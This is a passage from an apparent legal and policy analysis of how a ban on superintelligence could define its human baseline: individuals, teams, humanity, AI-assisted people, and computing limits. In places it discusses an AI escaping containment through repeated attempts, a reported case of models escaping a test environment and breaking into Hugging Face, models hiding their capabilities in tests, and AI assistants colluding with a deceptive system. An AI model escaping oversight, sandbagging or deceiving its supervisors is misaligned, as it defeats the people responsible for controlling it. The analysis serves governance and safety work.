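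States also differ in how hard they are to defeat. Iceland, for example, has no standing army. ControlAI's draft bill avoids choosing among states by naming Britain's institutions, which makes sense for a national law. The bill still has to rely on predictions about what a system could do to those institutions. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to stop a project, but a criminal court would need more than predictions.

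### One copy or thousands?

A developer can usually run many copies of an AI model, so it is odd to compare a single copy with a company of 1,000 engineers. If the law tests only one copy, a developer could stay below the threshold for superintelligence and then run 100,000 copies that together outperform the company. The definition of a "system" should therefore include copies working together.

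The number of copies of a machine can decide the result even when the copies don't cooperate. The machine in the earlier example solved 65% of the problems and lost to the team when any member's success counted. If five copies each try every problem and their failures are independent, at least one copy succeeds more than 99% of the time, and the machine wins. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, a fair test must at least give both sides the same number of attempts.

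A fair contest could give the AI and the human team equal budgets instead of equal numbers. Suppose 1,000 engineers cost $15 million a month, and one copy of the AI costs $5 an hour, or $3,600 for a 30-day month. The engineers' budget would pay for about 4,200 copies. If the price of computing then halved, it would pay for about 8,300, and the AI might cross the legal line, making its developer a criminal, even though the model hadn't changed. This makes some sense as a measure of danger, since cheaper chips let more copies run, but the law would have to give developers time to comply.

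Equal time can also mean either the same calendar time or the same amount of work at human speed. At 50 times human speed, within Amodei's range, a copy would do about four years of human work in a calendar month. If the law allowed it only a month's worth of work at human speed, it would have to stop after about 14 hours. Calendar time is the better choice for a law about containment, because a security team would face an escaping AI running at full speed. The length of the test matters too. In August 2025 Altman described AI as superhuman at one-minute tasks but far from matching people at thousand-hour ones, so a shorter test would have favoured the AI. Newer models may have narrowed that difference.

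The most sensible number of copies is probably the number the developer could run. In his essay, Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it. A regulator that knew the size of the training cluster could estimate the number before the developer ran any. Testing that many copies together would create much of the danger the ban is meant to prevent, so the regulator would have to test a small number and extrapolate.

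### A machine can escape before it surpasses the firm

A group baseline also makes a ban take effect later. In the earlier example of four successive releases, replacing the best individual with an expert team delayed the ban from Version 3 to Version 4. Using a large company as the baseline would delay it further. If the baseline were a leading AI laboratory, the ban would begin around the time the machine could take over the laboratory's research, which is when Good's intelligence explosion would start.

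A machine doesn't have to outperform an organisation to defeat it, which weakens the argument from containment. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, took a large number of its secret documents and gave them to journalists. He succeeded because he had access to the agency's computers and needed to succeed only once, not because he was better at intelligence work than the agency. An AI inside a developer's network would be in a similar position.

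Repeated attempts make the defenders' position worse. If a security team blocks 99% of escape attempts, and the attempts are independent, a machine that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting out. It could escape even if it were worse than the team at cybersecurity overall and far worse than the company at everything else. Defenders can improve their chances by shutting the machine down after its first failed attempt, if they notice it.

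A legislature that chooses a group baseline because institutions have to contain AI should therefore test directly whether a machine can escape, letting it try repeatedly against the security team's actual defences. ControlAI's draft moves in this direction by regulating precursor skills such as cyberattack. Separate rules of that kind would make a late baseline less dangerous, because the definition of superintelligence would no longer have to cover every machine that could escape.

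## Humanity as a whole as the baseline

A machine that could get past one developer's security team might still lose to the rest of the world, so some drafters set the baseline at humanity as a whole. The test could be whether a machine does better at cognitive tasks than all humans working together, or whether it could defeat everyone who resisted it. Drafters who have put this baseline into legal text have mostly chosen the second test.

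### Outthinking humanity and overpowering it

In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon described superintelligence as better at every cognitive task than any human, and "likely every human combined". Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His description is about thinking, so a machine could meet it without being able to overpower anybody. An example would be a machine that runs in one building with no network connection, controls no equipment, and only answers questions from operators who can cut its power.

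Bourgon would reply that persuasion and strategy are also abilities, so a machine that was better than everyone at everything would be better at persuading its operators to connect it. His host, Spencer Greenberg, raised the familiar objection that the smartest people don't run the world. Bourgon answered that charm and mathematical talent may be unrelated in humans, but an AI could have both. That seems right, and it makes the sealed building less reassuring. But even a perfectly persuasive AI would need someone willing to listen and enough time to act before anyone turned it off.

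A machine could also overpower humanity without outthinking it. Smallpox, which has no intelligence, killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Suppose a system is superhuman at designing pathogens and getting laboratories to make them, but worse than a first-year student at law, history and translation. It might kill everyone even though humanity working together would beat it at almost every task a regulator could set.

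In the earlier example of four successive releases, Version 4 beat humanity as a whole at 45 of the 100 tasks, while Version 2 did so at only 6. Version 2 could still be more dangerous if its 6 tasks included designing weapons and the developer had removed that skill before releasing Version 4.

### Definitions based on what a machine could do

Article II of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, uses the second meaning. It defines artificial superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is superhuman enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". There is no need to specify which humans the AI must outperform, because its performance is high enough if it would suffice to destroy everybody. The word "superhuman" still excludes some dangerous machines,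 such as a simple automatic launch system for nuclear weapons, which might kill billions without outperforming anyone at a cognitive task.

The pathogen designer would meet this definition because Article II doesn't require a machine to be good at anything else. It would not meet the definition in the paper's introduction, which covers every cognitive task.

The alternative test in the Sanders–Casar bill is easier to meet, because a machine can disempower people without killing them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes the bill as covering systems that could destroy humanity or take away human control. A machine that could take over the world's governments through bribery and blackmail, but could not kill everyone, would be superintelligent under the bill but not under Article II.

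Britain's "kill switch" amendment, which Alex Sobel proposed in 2026, defines superintelligence by three abilities, without comparing AI with humans. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the AI must be able to threaten national security without human help, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". ControlAI says this could become the first definition of superintelligence in law. It had defined the term this way before, in a statement by Miotti that California Insider quotes.

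The amendment is less definite than ControlAI suggests. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) lists AI with these three abilities among the possible causes of emergencies, on which ministers would have to report every six months. Under the amendment, such AI includes "systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". Superintelligence is therefore one example of a dangerous system, and the amendment does not explain how it differs from the others.

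If a later statute did adopt the three abilities as a definition, much would depend on whether "and" requires a system to have all three. Mondaq reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They arguably escaped human oversight, but they did not upend international stability. A court would also have to decide whose oversight a machine must be able to escape. Evading one inattentive engineer takes much less capability than evading a government, so the court would still have to choose a human baseline when interpreting "oversight".

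The kill switch would not depend on any definition of superintelligence. A minister could shut down a data centre if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. This test suits an emergency power because officials can investigate something that has already gone wrong, whereas a ban has to apply before anything does.

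### Why define superintelligence by defeat?

Supporters of a ban fear a machine because it could kill or subjugate everyone, not because it writes better contracts than the best lawyer. Article II prohibits machines with that ability. The other baselines rely on test scores, which may not increase as the danger increases.

A definition based on defeat also avoids most of the practical difficulties of using individuals or teams as the baseline. The regulator doesn't have to choose a percentile, find the world's best negotiator or decide how much crosswords should count. A developer can't keep a dangerous machine lawful by leaving it bad at poetry, since a weakness matters only if it would stop the machine from winning.

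The comparison automatically includes humanity's institutions and tools. People would resist with armies, vaccines and computers, so a machine meets the definition only if it could win in spite of them. The machine's own inventions count too. Bourgon compares humanity's position with that of people first facing European guns. They could see how few men had come by ship, and might reasonably have expected to win. A regulator who looked only at test scores could similarly underestimate a machine that could invent new weapons.

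### Nobody can run the test

The obvious objection is that no regulator could let a machine try to destroy humanity to find out whether it can. A successful attempt would leave nobody to enforce the law, and if the attempt failed, the developer could cite the failure in court as evidence that the machine was not superintelligent.

A regulator could instead test separate skills, such as breaking into networks, manipulating people and designing weapons. But a machine with all these skills might be unable to combine them against real opposition. A machine that did badly on some tests might be hiding what it could do, or know a method the testers hadn't considered. Expert witnesses would disagree about all of this, and the prosecution would have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

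"Could" is also vague. Suppose the experts agreed that a machine would have a 10% chance of destroying humanity if it tried. A court might well hold that the machine does not meet Article II because it would probably fail. Yet MIRI's paper argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction from AI is unacceptable, which presumably means the ban should cover that machine. A statute could specify a probability, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

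The chance of success would also depend on the machine's access to outside resources. The machine in the sealed building might have almost no chance, while an identical copy with internet access and a bank account might have a good one. The safest rule would be to judge a system by the access it could plausibly obtain, since a developer can connect it in minutes.

### Computing limits in place of the test

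MIRI's drafters don't expect anyone to run this test. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments have to halt AI development before somebody trains a dangerous system. Article I prohibits activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. Article II adds a presumption that AI development is aimed at creating superintelligence if it is unauthorised and exceeds the agreement's limits on the number of arithmetical operations used in training.

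| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

Outside monitored facilities, the agreement also prohibits any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer would struggle to complete a prohibited run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

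An inspector can enforce these rules without comparing the model with humans. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, it has broken the limit regardless of how capable the model is.

The presumption matters most in disputes between countries. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article XII lets countries with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence impose sanctions or, in extreme cases, launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Under the presumption, a government that had allowed a prohibited run could not excuse it by claiming that its scientists only wanted to improve weather forecasts. An innocent developer would need advance permission, which the agreement's technical body can give for some specialised purposes, such as medicine.

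American criminal law would leave less room for such a presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the jury might have thought the law required it to presume the defendant's intent. Congress could avoid the problem by criminalizing the training run itself, whatever its purpose. Article IV already requires each country to prohibit such runs.

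ControlAI's draft of the British bill uses a more limited presumption. If a developer's work materially improved a precursor skill, such as cyberattack, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. To prove recklessness, the prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk, or accepted it when a reasonable person would not have.

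Computing limits are easy to apply, but MIRI's would prohibit a great deal of training that has not so far caused a catastrophe. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, used roughly four and five times the permitted amount of computation, respectively. By 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under MIRI's limit, countries could keep using existing models but not train new ones on that scale. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would begin at ten times MIRI's limit, and the testing programme in S. 2938 at a hundred times.

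MIRI's drafters defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that a limit set too high could be catastrophic, but they don't claim the figure is exact. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that uses the same definition of superintelligence, describes many of its numerical limits as best guesses that need further study.

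### What remains for the human baseline to do

Officials would have to keep revising the limits, because developers learn to get the same results with less computing. MIRI's paper cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations today. The paper also cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

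To choose a new limit, officials need some idea of what models trained at that scale could do. According to MIRI, Article XIII lets the agreement's technical body test new models securely for this purpose. The testers would presumably look for signs that a model was getting closer to being able to defeat humanity. The human baseline is much easier to use for setting limits than in a criminal trial, because officials can lower a limit when the evidence is worrying and raise it again if the worry proves unfounded.

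The definition would also matter for machines that fall below the limits. If a researcher discovered a way to train a dangerous system with only 10²¹ operations, the run would need no approval and the presumption would not apply. MIRI's agreement restricts AI research partly to prevent such discoveries. If one happened anyway, countries could punish the forbidden research, but to treat the machine as superintelligent they would have to show what it could do to humanity.

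Existing models pose a similar problem. The limits apply to training, so a model trained before the agreement took effect could remain in use even if it later proved more dangerous than anyone had realised. MIRI's paper acknowledges that, once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. They would have to decide which existing models were dangerous enough to restrict, and the size of a model's training run would be a poor guide.

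For these cases, a legislature could keep the definition based on defeat but require less proof before a regulator acts. The regulator could order a developer to shut down a system if it had reasonable grounds to believe the system could overpower humanity. Sobel's amendment similarly requires only reasonable grounds for shutting down a data centre. That standard is too weak to justify a prison sentence by itself, but the law could make it a crime to disobey the order. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the developer knew about the order and kept the system running.

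## Unaided humans or humans working with AI

A definition based on performance needs a rule about which tools the humans may use, unlike one based on defeating humanity. If a law compares a machine with the best living mathematician, it has to specify whether she works with a pencil, ordinary software, or the best AI model she can buy.

### OpenAI's definition

The most prominent text to use AI-assisted humans as the baseline is OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas released in April. Its opening, reproduced in Patheos' *OpenAI’s Proposed “Industrial Policy”*, describes superintelligence as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". Grammatically, "they" could mean the AI systems, but The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* takes it to mean the humans, which is surely right. Forrest and Caravello,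 in the podcast *Superintelligence Status Report* for the law firm Paul, Weiss, called the comparison with AI-assisted humans new. Forrest added that the definition of superintelligence keeps getting more demanding as people expect more of AGI.

Summaries of OpenAI's definition can easily omit the clause about assistance. On the day of the release, Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a "New Deal"*, described superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans, without mentioning assistance. A legislator who took the definition from that report would set a lower baseline than OpenAI did.

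OpenAI's Sam Altman has used both baselines. In September 2025, he said that AI would start to feel like superintelligence when it made discoveries that "humans cannot make on their own", according to Fortune (2025). "On their own" suggests people without AI. That December, in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, he offered a "candidate definition" under which a superintelligent system would be a better US president, chief executive or head of a large scientific laboratory than any person could be, even one assisted by AI. In a speech two months later, quoted in The News' *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026), he again compared AI with chief executives and the best scientists, but did not mention AI assistance. He may only have been speaking loosely, but a court looking for the ordinary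 meaning of "superintelligence" could find support for either baseline in his statements alone.

### Why either comparison might be right

The best reason to allow AI in the human baseline is that people already work with it. If a radiologist with good software finds every tumour that a machine finds, it matters little to her patients that the machine would outperform her if she worked without the software. Engineers who supervise an advanced system can also use other AI systems to read its code and search its records for signs of deception, so the system is beyond their control only if it can defeat them and their tools together.

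This argument assumes that the tools are reliable. An assistant that is a copy of the supervised system may miss the same errors, and if the system is trying to deceive its supervisors, the copy may help it.

An AI-assisted baseline also benefits AI companies because it keeps more of their products legal. Lucia Velasco, an economist whom Goldman interviewed, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate its paper was meant to start. She was talking about the whole paper, not the definition in particular. The paper does not propose a ban on superintelligence, so OpenAI probably didn't choose its definition to escape one. But a legislature that borrowed the definition for a ban would be using a baseline written by a company the ban would regulate.

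Unaided humans are a steadier baseline, since their abilities don't jump whenever a company releases a better model. But machines may surpass them early. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* claims that existing systems can outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions, and human contestants in these competitions generally can't use AI.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future, asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" means that the machines must work without human help. The definition does not specify which tools the workers may use, so the baseline could be unaided humans or humans working with AI. One respondent might imagine an accountant with a spreadsheet, and another an accountant with a leading AI model. They could give very different dates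 without disagreeing about the pace of AI.

The choice also affects a proposal that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence can be, with safeguards in place before each step up. Altman wrote in a post that the limits should be "relative to people" and could increase "as human capabilities grow" (reproduced in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

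If those capabilities include what people can do with AI, each release raises the limit for the next, and only the safeguards would slow the growth in AI capabilities. Suppose people with AI score 100, and the limit is 20% above them. A company releases a system that scores 120. People who use it can then score 120, so the limit rises to 144. After five such releases, people with AI score about 249, although their unaided abilities haven't changed.

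OpenAI's preferred measure for these thresholds, perplexity, does not have this problem because it can rank models without testing any people. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and NDTV Profit reports that the company wants to use it alongside other evaluations. But because it involves no human testing, it can't show how far a model is ahead of people. Predicting text is also a poor proxy for human ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at it than even small language models.

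### The person who copies the answer

OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which AI assists the humans. If the humans may use the system under test, they can submit its answers unchanged, so the system can never outperform the best they can do.

Suppose a regulator sets 100 problems. The system solves 80, and the best human expert, working without AI, solves 60, including 10 that the system gets wrong. If she works with the system, her score depends on how she uses it.

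| What the expert does | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Works without the system | 60 |
| Submits all the system's answers unchanged | 80 |
| Always recognises which answer is right, hers or the system's | 90 |
| Overrules the system often, spoiling 12 right answers and correcting 4 wrong ones | 72 |

The system solves 20 more problems than the unaided expert. If she can use the system, it ties with her when she copies its answers and loses to her when her judgement is perfect. If the developer improves the system until it solves 99 problems, she can also solve 99 by copying. Even a system that solves all 100 only ties with her. However capable the system becomes, it does not "outperform" an expert who can use it.

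The last row shows that people working with the system can do worse than if they had copied its answers, so a regulator who tested real experts might find that the system beat them. The developer would reply that the experts could have copied, and that OpenAI's definition concerns what the smartest humans can achieve, not how some of them performed in one test. This is a good reply, because an expert who scores 72 with a tool that scores 80 has used it badly.

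Speed is a partial exception. If a system defends a computer network in milliseconds, a person who approves each step will make it slower and therefore worse. If she lets it act without approval to avoid the delay, there is no human contribution left to measure.

Whether a system counts as superintelligent can also depend on whether its developer keeps it private. If the law compares the system with people who can use any AI on the market, a private system can outperform them because they can't use it. Once the developer sells it, everyone can match its performance by copying its answers, so it no longer meets the definition. A ban based on that definition would apply to the system as a laboratory prototype but stop applying when millions of people could use it.

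The wording "match or exceed", as in the Senate's testing bill, avoids the impossibility. A system matches the assisted expert once she can no longer improve on its answers. In the example, either the system would have to solve the 10 problems that only she can solve, or she would have to lose the ability to tell when it was wrong.

### Restricting the tools

The simplest fix is to let people use only older AI. Suppose an older model solves 65 of the 100 problems, and the expert solves 74 with its help. The new system, which solves 80, would then outperform her. The law would still have to set a cut-off date, but a system could meet the definition.

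A regulator would need to keep the older model running. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, about two years after releasing it, and a company facing prosecution would have little reason to preserve a model that might be used to help convict it. Models that anyone can download are safer because a regulator can store a copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes training limits that would make the choice of tools easier, because the AI that people could lawfully use would change much more slowly.

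Another fix is to let the expert use any AI except the system under test. This fails if a competitor sells an equally good system. Suppose two companies each have a system that solves 80 problems. When either system is tested, the expert can copy the other's answers and score at least 80, so neither counts as superintelligent. If one company then goes bankrupt and its system is no longer available, the remaining system may count as superintelligent, although nobody has altered it.

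A developer could also stay within the law by releasing improvements gradually. Suppose each version solves three more problems than the last, and an expert can add five to the score of any version she uses. A version that solves 80 is compared with an expert using its predecessor, which solves 77, so she scores 82. When the next version solves 83, she uses the one that solves 80 and scores 85. She stays ahead until the test runs out of problems. A developer who reached the same level in one large step would break the law, so the definition would measure the size of the step rather than the capability of the system.

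A statute could close both loopholes by excluding every AI system of similar ability, but it would then need a test for "similar". It would be easier to exclude AI trained with more than a stated amount of computation, or to list the permitted models by name.

### Does the human still add anything?

The remaining fix is to let people use the system under test and test whether they improve its results. The system meets the definition if the best experts can't do better with it than it does alone. This approach doesn't require anyone to choose a set of permitted tools.

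Altman has suggested something close to this, using chess as his model. *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter than AI* (Dyos, 2025) summarises an earlier interview in which he said that computers first lost to people at chess and then beat them, but that people and computers together could beat computers alone. Altman told Kantrowitz that this period also ended, and that the person then only made the computer's play worse. He thought "something like that" could be a useful framework for superintelligence.

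The middle period lasted long enough to matter to a legislature. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers apparently removed much of Kasparov's advantage by helping both players avoid tactical mistakes.

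In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. By Kasparov's account, human-computer teams were also stronger than Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer. Yet that same summer Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's ten best players, winning five games and drawing one. In chess, a ban based on unaided humans would therefore have applied at least eight years before one based on humans working with computers.

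It is much harder to say when people stopped adding anything to the computer's play. Correspondence chess still allows players to consult computers, and almost every game at the highest level now ends in a draw. A person who slightly improves the computer's moves may gain nothing, because the opponent's computer already plays well enough to draw. The results therefore can't show whether a player did this or copied every move.

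The 2005 winners also show that the best unaided human may not be the best human with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) similarly found, in data on 667 people, that the ability to solve problems with AI was distinct from the ability to solve them alone. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI, but not without it. A regulator who recruited prizewinners and gave them an unfamiliar model could therefore set the baseline too low.

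### How human-AI pairs perform

Outside chess, adding a person to a good AI system often makes the results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone in each experiment, the people or the AI.

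When people alone did better than the AI, combining the two usually improved on both, but when the AI did better, adding people usually lowered its performance. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule correct answers and accept wrong ones.

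Superintelligence would be an extreme case of a machine that outperforms its users. The meta-analysis suggests that typical users would stop improving a machine's results long before it reached that level. If a law's only test were whether typical users improve a system's results, it could ban some ordinary software. The hotel-review program would already meet that test because people made its results worse, even though it was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

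These experiments are weaker evidence about the best experts, because they report averages over groups of participants, many of whom had no special skill. Most also predate the widespread use of chatbots. About nine in ten of the results came from tasks in which people chose between set options. Combinations of humans and AI did better on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but there were too few of these results to establish a gain over the better of the two working alone.

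Later studies of medicine fit the same pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic cases to 70 clinicians. Those with conventional resources averaged 75%, and those who saw an AI's opinion before forming their own averaged 85%. The AI alone still did slightly better, so the clinicians added little or nothing to its performance.

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. AI models given the full scenarios identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources. Some of those using the models left out important symptoms, and others ignored correct suggestions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but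 the experiment shows how much the result can depend on the user rather than the model.

If the law uses the best experts, it is hard to prove that they add nothing to a system's performance. Suppose a system solves 80% of problems alone, and a developer claims that an expert working with it can raise this to 81%. If the regulator tests the system alone and the expert with the system on separate sets of 100 problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points, far more than the claimed improvement. Detecting a one-point difference at two standard errors would take about 12,800 problems in each set. Using the same problems for both would reduce the number, but no expert could work on thousands of hard problems in a reasonable time. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would have to rule out even a very small contribution from the expert.

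A legislature could instead count human help only if it improves the system's score by a minimum amount. For example, it might treat a system as superintelligent if the best experts on a panel improved its score by less than five points on at least 90 of 100 kinds of task. The tasks would have to state the goal in full, because a client always has information about what she wants that the system lacks, and she could use it to improve the score without being good at the task.

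Cost could also break the tie between a machine and a person who copies its answers. The person's pay is added to the cost of the machine, so the machine is cheaper without her. AI Impacts' phrase "better and more cheaply" is close, but a statute would need "at least as well, and more cheaply", since a machine can't do better than its own copied answers. This would be a sensible test of whether employers will replace their staff, but it is a weaker test of danger, because a developer could keep a dangerous system lawful by raising its price.

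### What counts as unaided?

Choosing unaided humans avoids the problem of copied answers, but "unaided" has to allow some tools, since hardly anyone does skilled work without them. Even among strict competitions that exclude AI, one can allow far more help than another. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad may bring pens, rulers and compasses but no calculators, while teams at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest share a computer and can bring 25 pages of printed notes.

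*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of medical diagnosis, shows how much can depend on the rules. It turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or AI had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Microsoft's system, working with an OpenAI model, correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of cases. Twenty-one experienced doctors from Britain and the United States, who attempted some of the same cases, averaged 20%.

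The doctors could not use search engines, AI or other online medical sources. Microsoft acknowledged that they also worked without the colleagues and textbooks they might normally consult, and defended this as a fair comparison with raw human performance. It is fair as a measure of what a doctor can remember and work out alone. But the AI could use the huge amount of medical writing it was trained on, while the doctors couldn't look up a rare disease. The doctors were also generalists, and a hospital would probably refer such cases to specialists.

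The study therefore doesn't show how far ahead the machine was of doctors working as they usually do. Textbooks and a colleague might have raised their 20% a little or a lot. If a statute said only "unaided", the prosecution would cite the 20%, and the developer would argue that a doctor with a textbook is still unaided because no machine is doing her thinking.

A rule that allows ordinary software but forbids AI is clearer, though some ordinary software now includes AI. Search engines put AI-written summaries above their results, and word processors offer to finish sentences, so a regulator would have to provide versions without these features. A person who learned her methods from an AI tutor is still working unaided if she uses no AI during the test.

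Some tools that use AI only give a person the same access to a task that others have. A blind mathematician might use AI software to read out a diagram, and many hearing aids use machine learning to separate speech from noise. Barring these tools would exclude some of the best people from the baseline for reasons unrelated to their ability at the task.

International law has dealt with a similar problem for eyesight. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", which it defines as "the naked eye" or "the eye with corrective eyesight devices". A soldier wearing glasses therefore counts as having unenhanced vision, but one looking through binoculars does not. The distinction matters because binoculars concentrate light, so a laser that is harmless to the naked eye can injure someone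 using them.

A ban on superintelligence could copy this method by defining "unaided" to allow devices that correct an impairment but not those that extend ordinary ability. The distinction is easier to apply to eyesight, because opticians have a standard of normal vision, and the Protocol defines blindness partly by a score on an eye chart. Most cognitive tasks have no comparable standard. A spelling checker may correct a dyslexic novelist's impairment, but it also helps a careless writer without dyslexia, and a calculator lets almost anyone do arithmetic that very few people could do in their heads.

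For most tools, a list would work better than a general principle. The statute could allow books, calculators, named software and assistive devices that don't solve any part of the task, and forbid everything else. If the legislature preferred AI-assisted humans, it could add particular AI models to the list, and the regulator could test people with and without them to determine how much they raised the baseline.

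## Fixing the baseline at a date or letting it move

A law can specify which tools people may use in the comparison without specifying which year's people it means. With a fixed-date baseline, a machine has to surpass humans as they performed in a named year. With a moving baseline, it has to surpass humans as they perform when the regulator tests it. The men's world record for 100 metres was 10.6 seconds in 1912 and has been 9.58 seconds since 2009. A robot that runs the distance in 10 seconds would beat the best human under a baseline fixed at 1912, but not under a moving baseline if it were tested today.

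If the baseline is fixed at a date, developers know where the limit is. If a regulator publishes the scores that people achieved in 2026, a company can check its system against them at any time, and the limit won't change halfway through a training run. A moving baseline gives less warning, though a regulator could publish a new score each January and apply it for the whole year.

A fixed date also keeps the limit from rising with the technology it restrains. Altman's proposed limits "relative to people" would rise with each AI release if the baseline included what people can do with AI.

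The argument for a moving baseline is that the ban should depend on whether people can supervise the machine today. Suppose auditors in 2026 can't follow a trading system closely enough to catch fraud, but by 2036 they have better training and software and catch nearly all of it. A law with its baseline fixed at 2026 would ban a machine that people had learned to control. People could also lose skills by relying on AI and become worse at noticing its mistakes. A moving baseline would fall with their skills, so the ban would apply sooner, while a fixed one would compare the machine with people more capable than its actual supervisors.

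This argument is strongest when people improve through their own training or better institutions. It is much weaker when they improve by copying answers from newer AI, because people who copy a machine's answers are not supervising it.

### Dates already in use

Some AI companies have written fixed dates into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures models' biological and chemical weapons capabilities against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the "High" capability threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what unlimited access to those tools would give them.

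Fixing the baseline at 2021 keeps a series of small increases from being overlooked. Suppose each of five successive models makes a novice 15% more likely to succeed than the model before it. No single model adds much, but together they double the novice's chances. A comparison with 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, captures the whole increase.

For AI research, the framework fixes the baseline at 2024. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". The threshold would be harder to reach if the baseline moved with the researchers, because they already have AI assistants. By OpenAI's count, AI agents contribute 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving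 AI*, 2026).

The framework's higher threshold, "Critical", uses a fixed year as the baseline for the pace of progress. A model can meet the threshold by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. It can also meet it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", for which OpenAI gives no baseline date.

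A threshold can include a date and still be imprecise. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI's framework for defining neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". It estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold applied.

The dates may not last either. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is rewriting it as its models approach or cross the thresholds. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI announced in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released externally that met the High threshold for self-improvement. A company can change its own baseline as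 soon as it becomes inconvenient, while a date in a statute binds developers until the legislature amends it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document on how the company meets its legal obligations, keeps the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for biological and chemical weapons. Its highest tier for loss of control, which is the closest to a definition of superintelligence, covers a model "superior to the most expert humans" at most complex projects. Like the bills, that tier sets no date for the human baseline and has no rule about tools.

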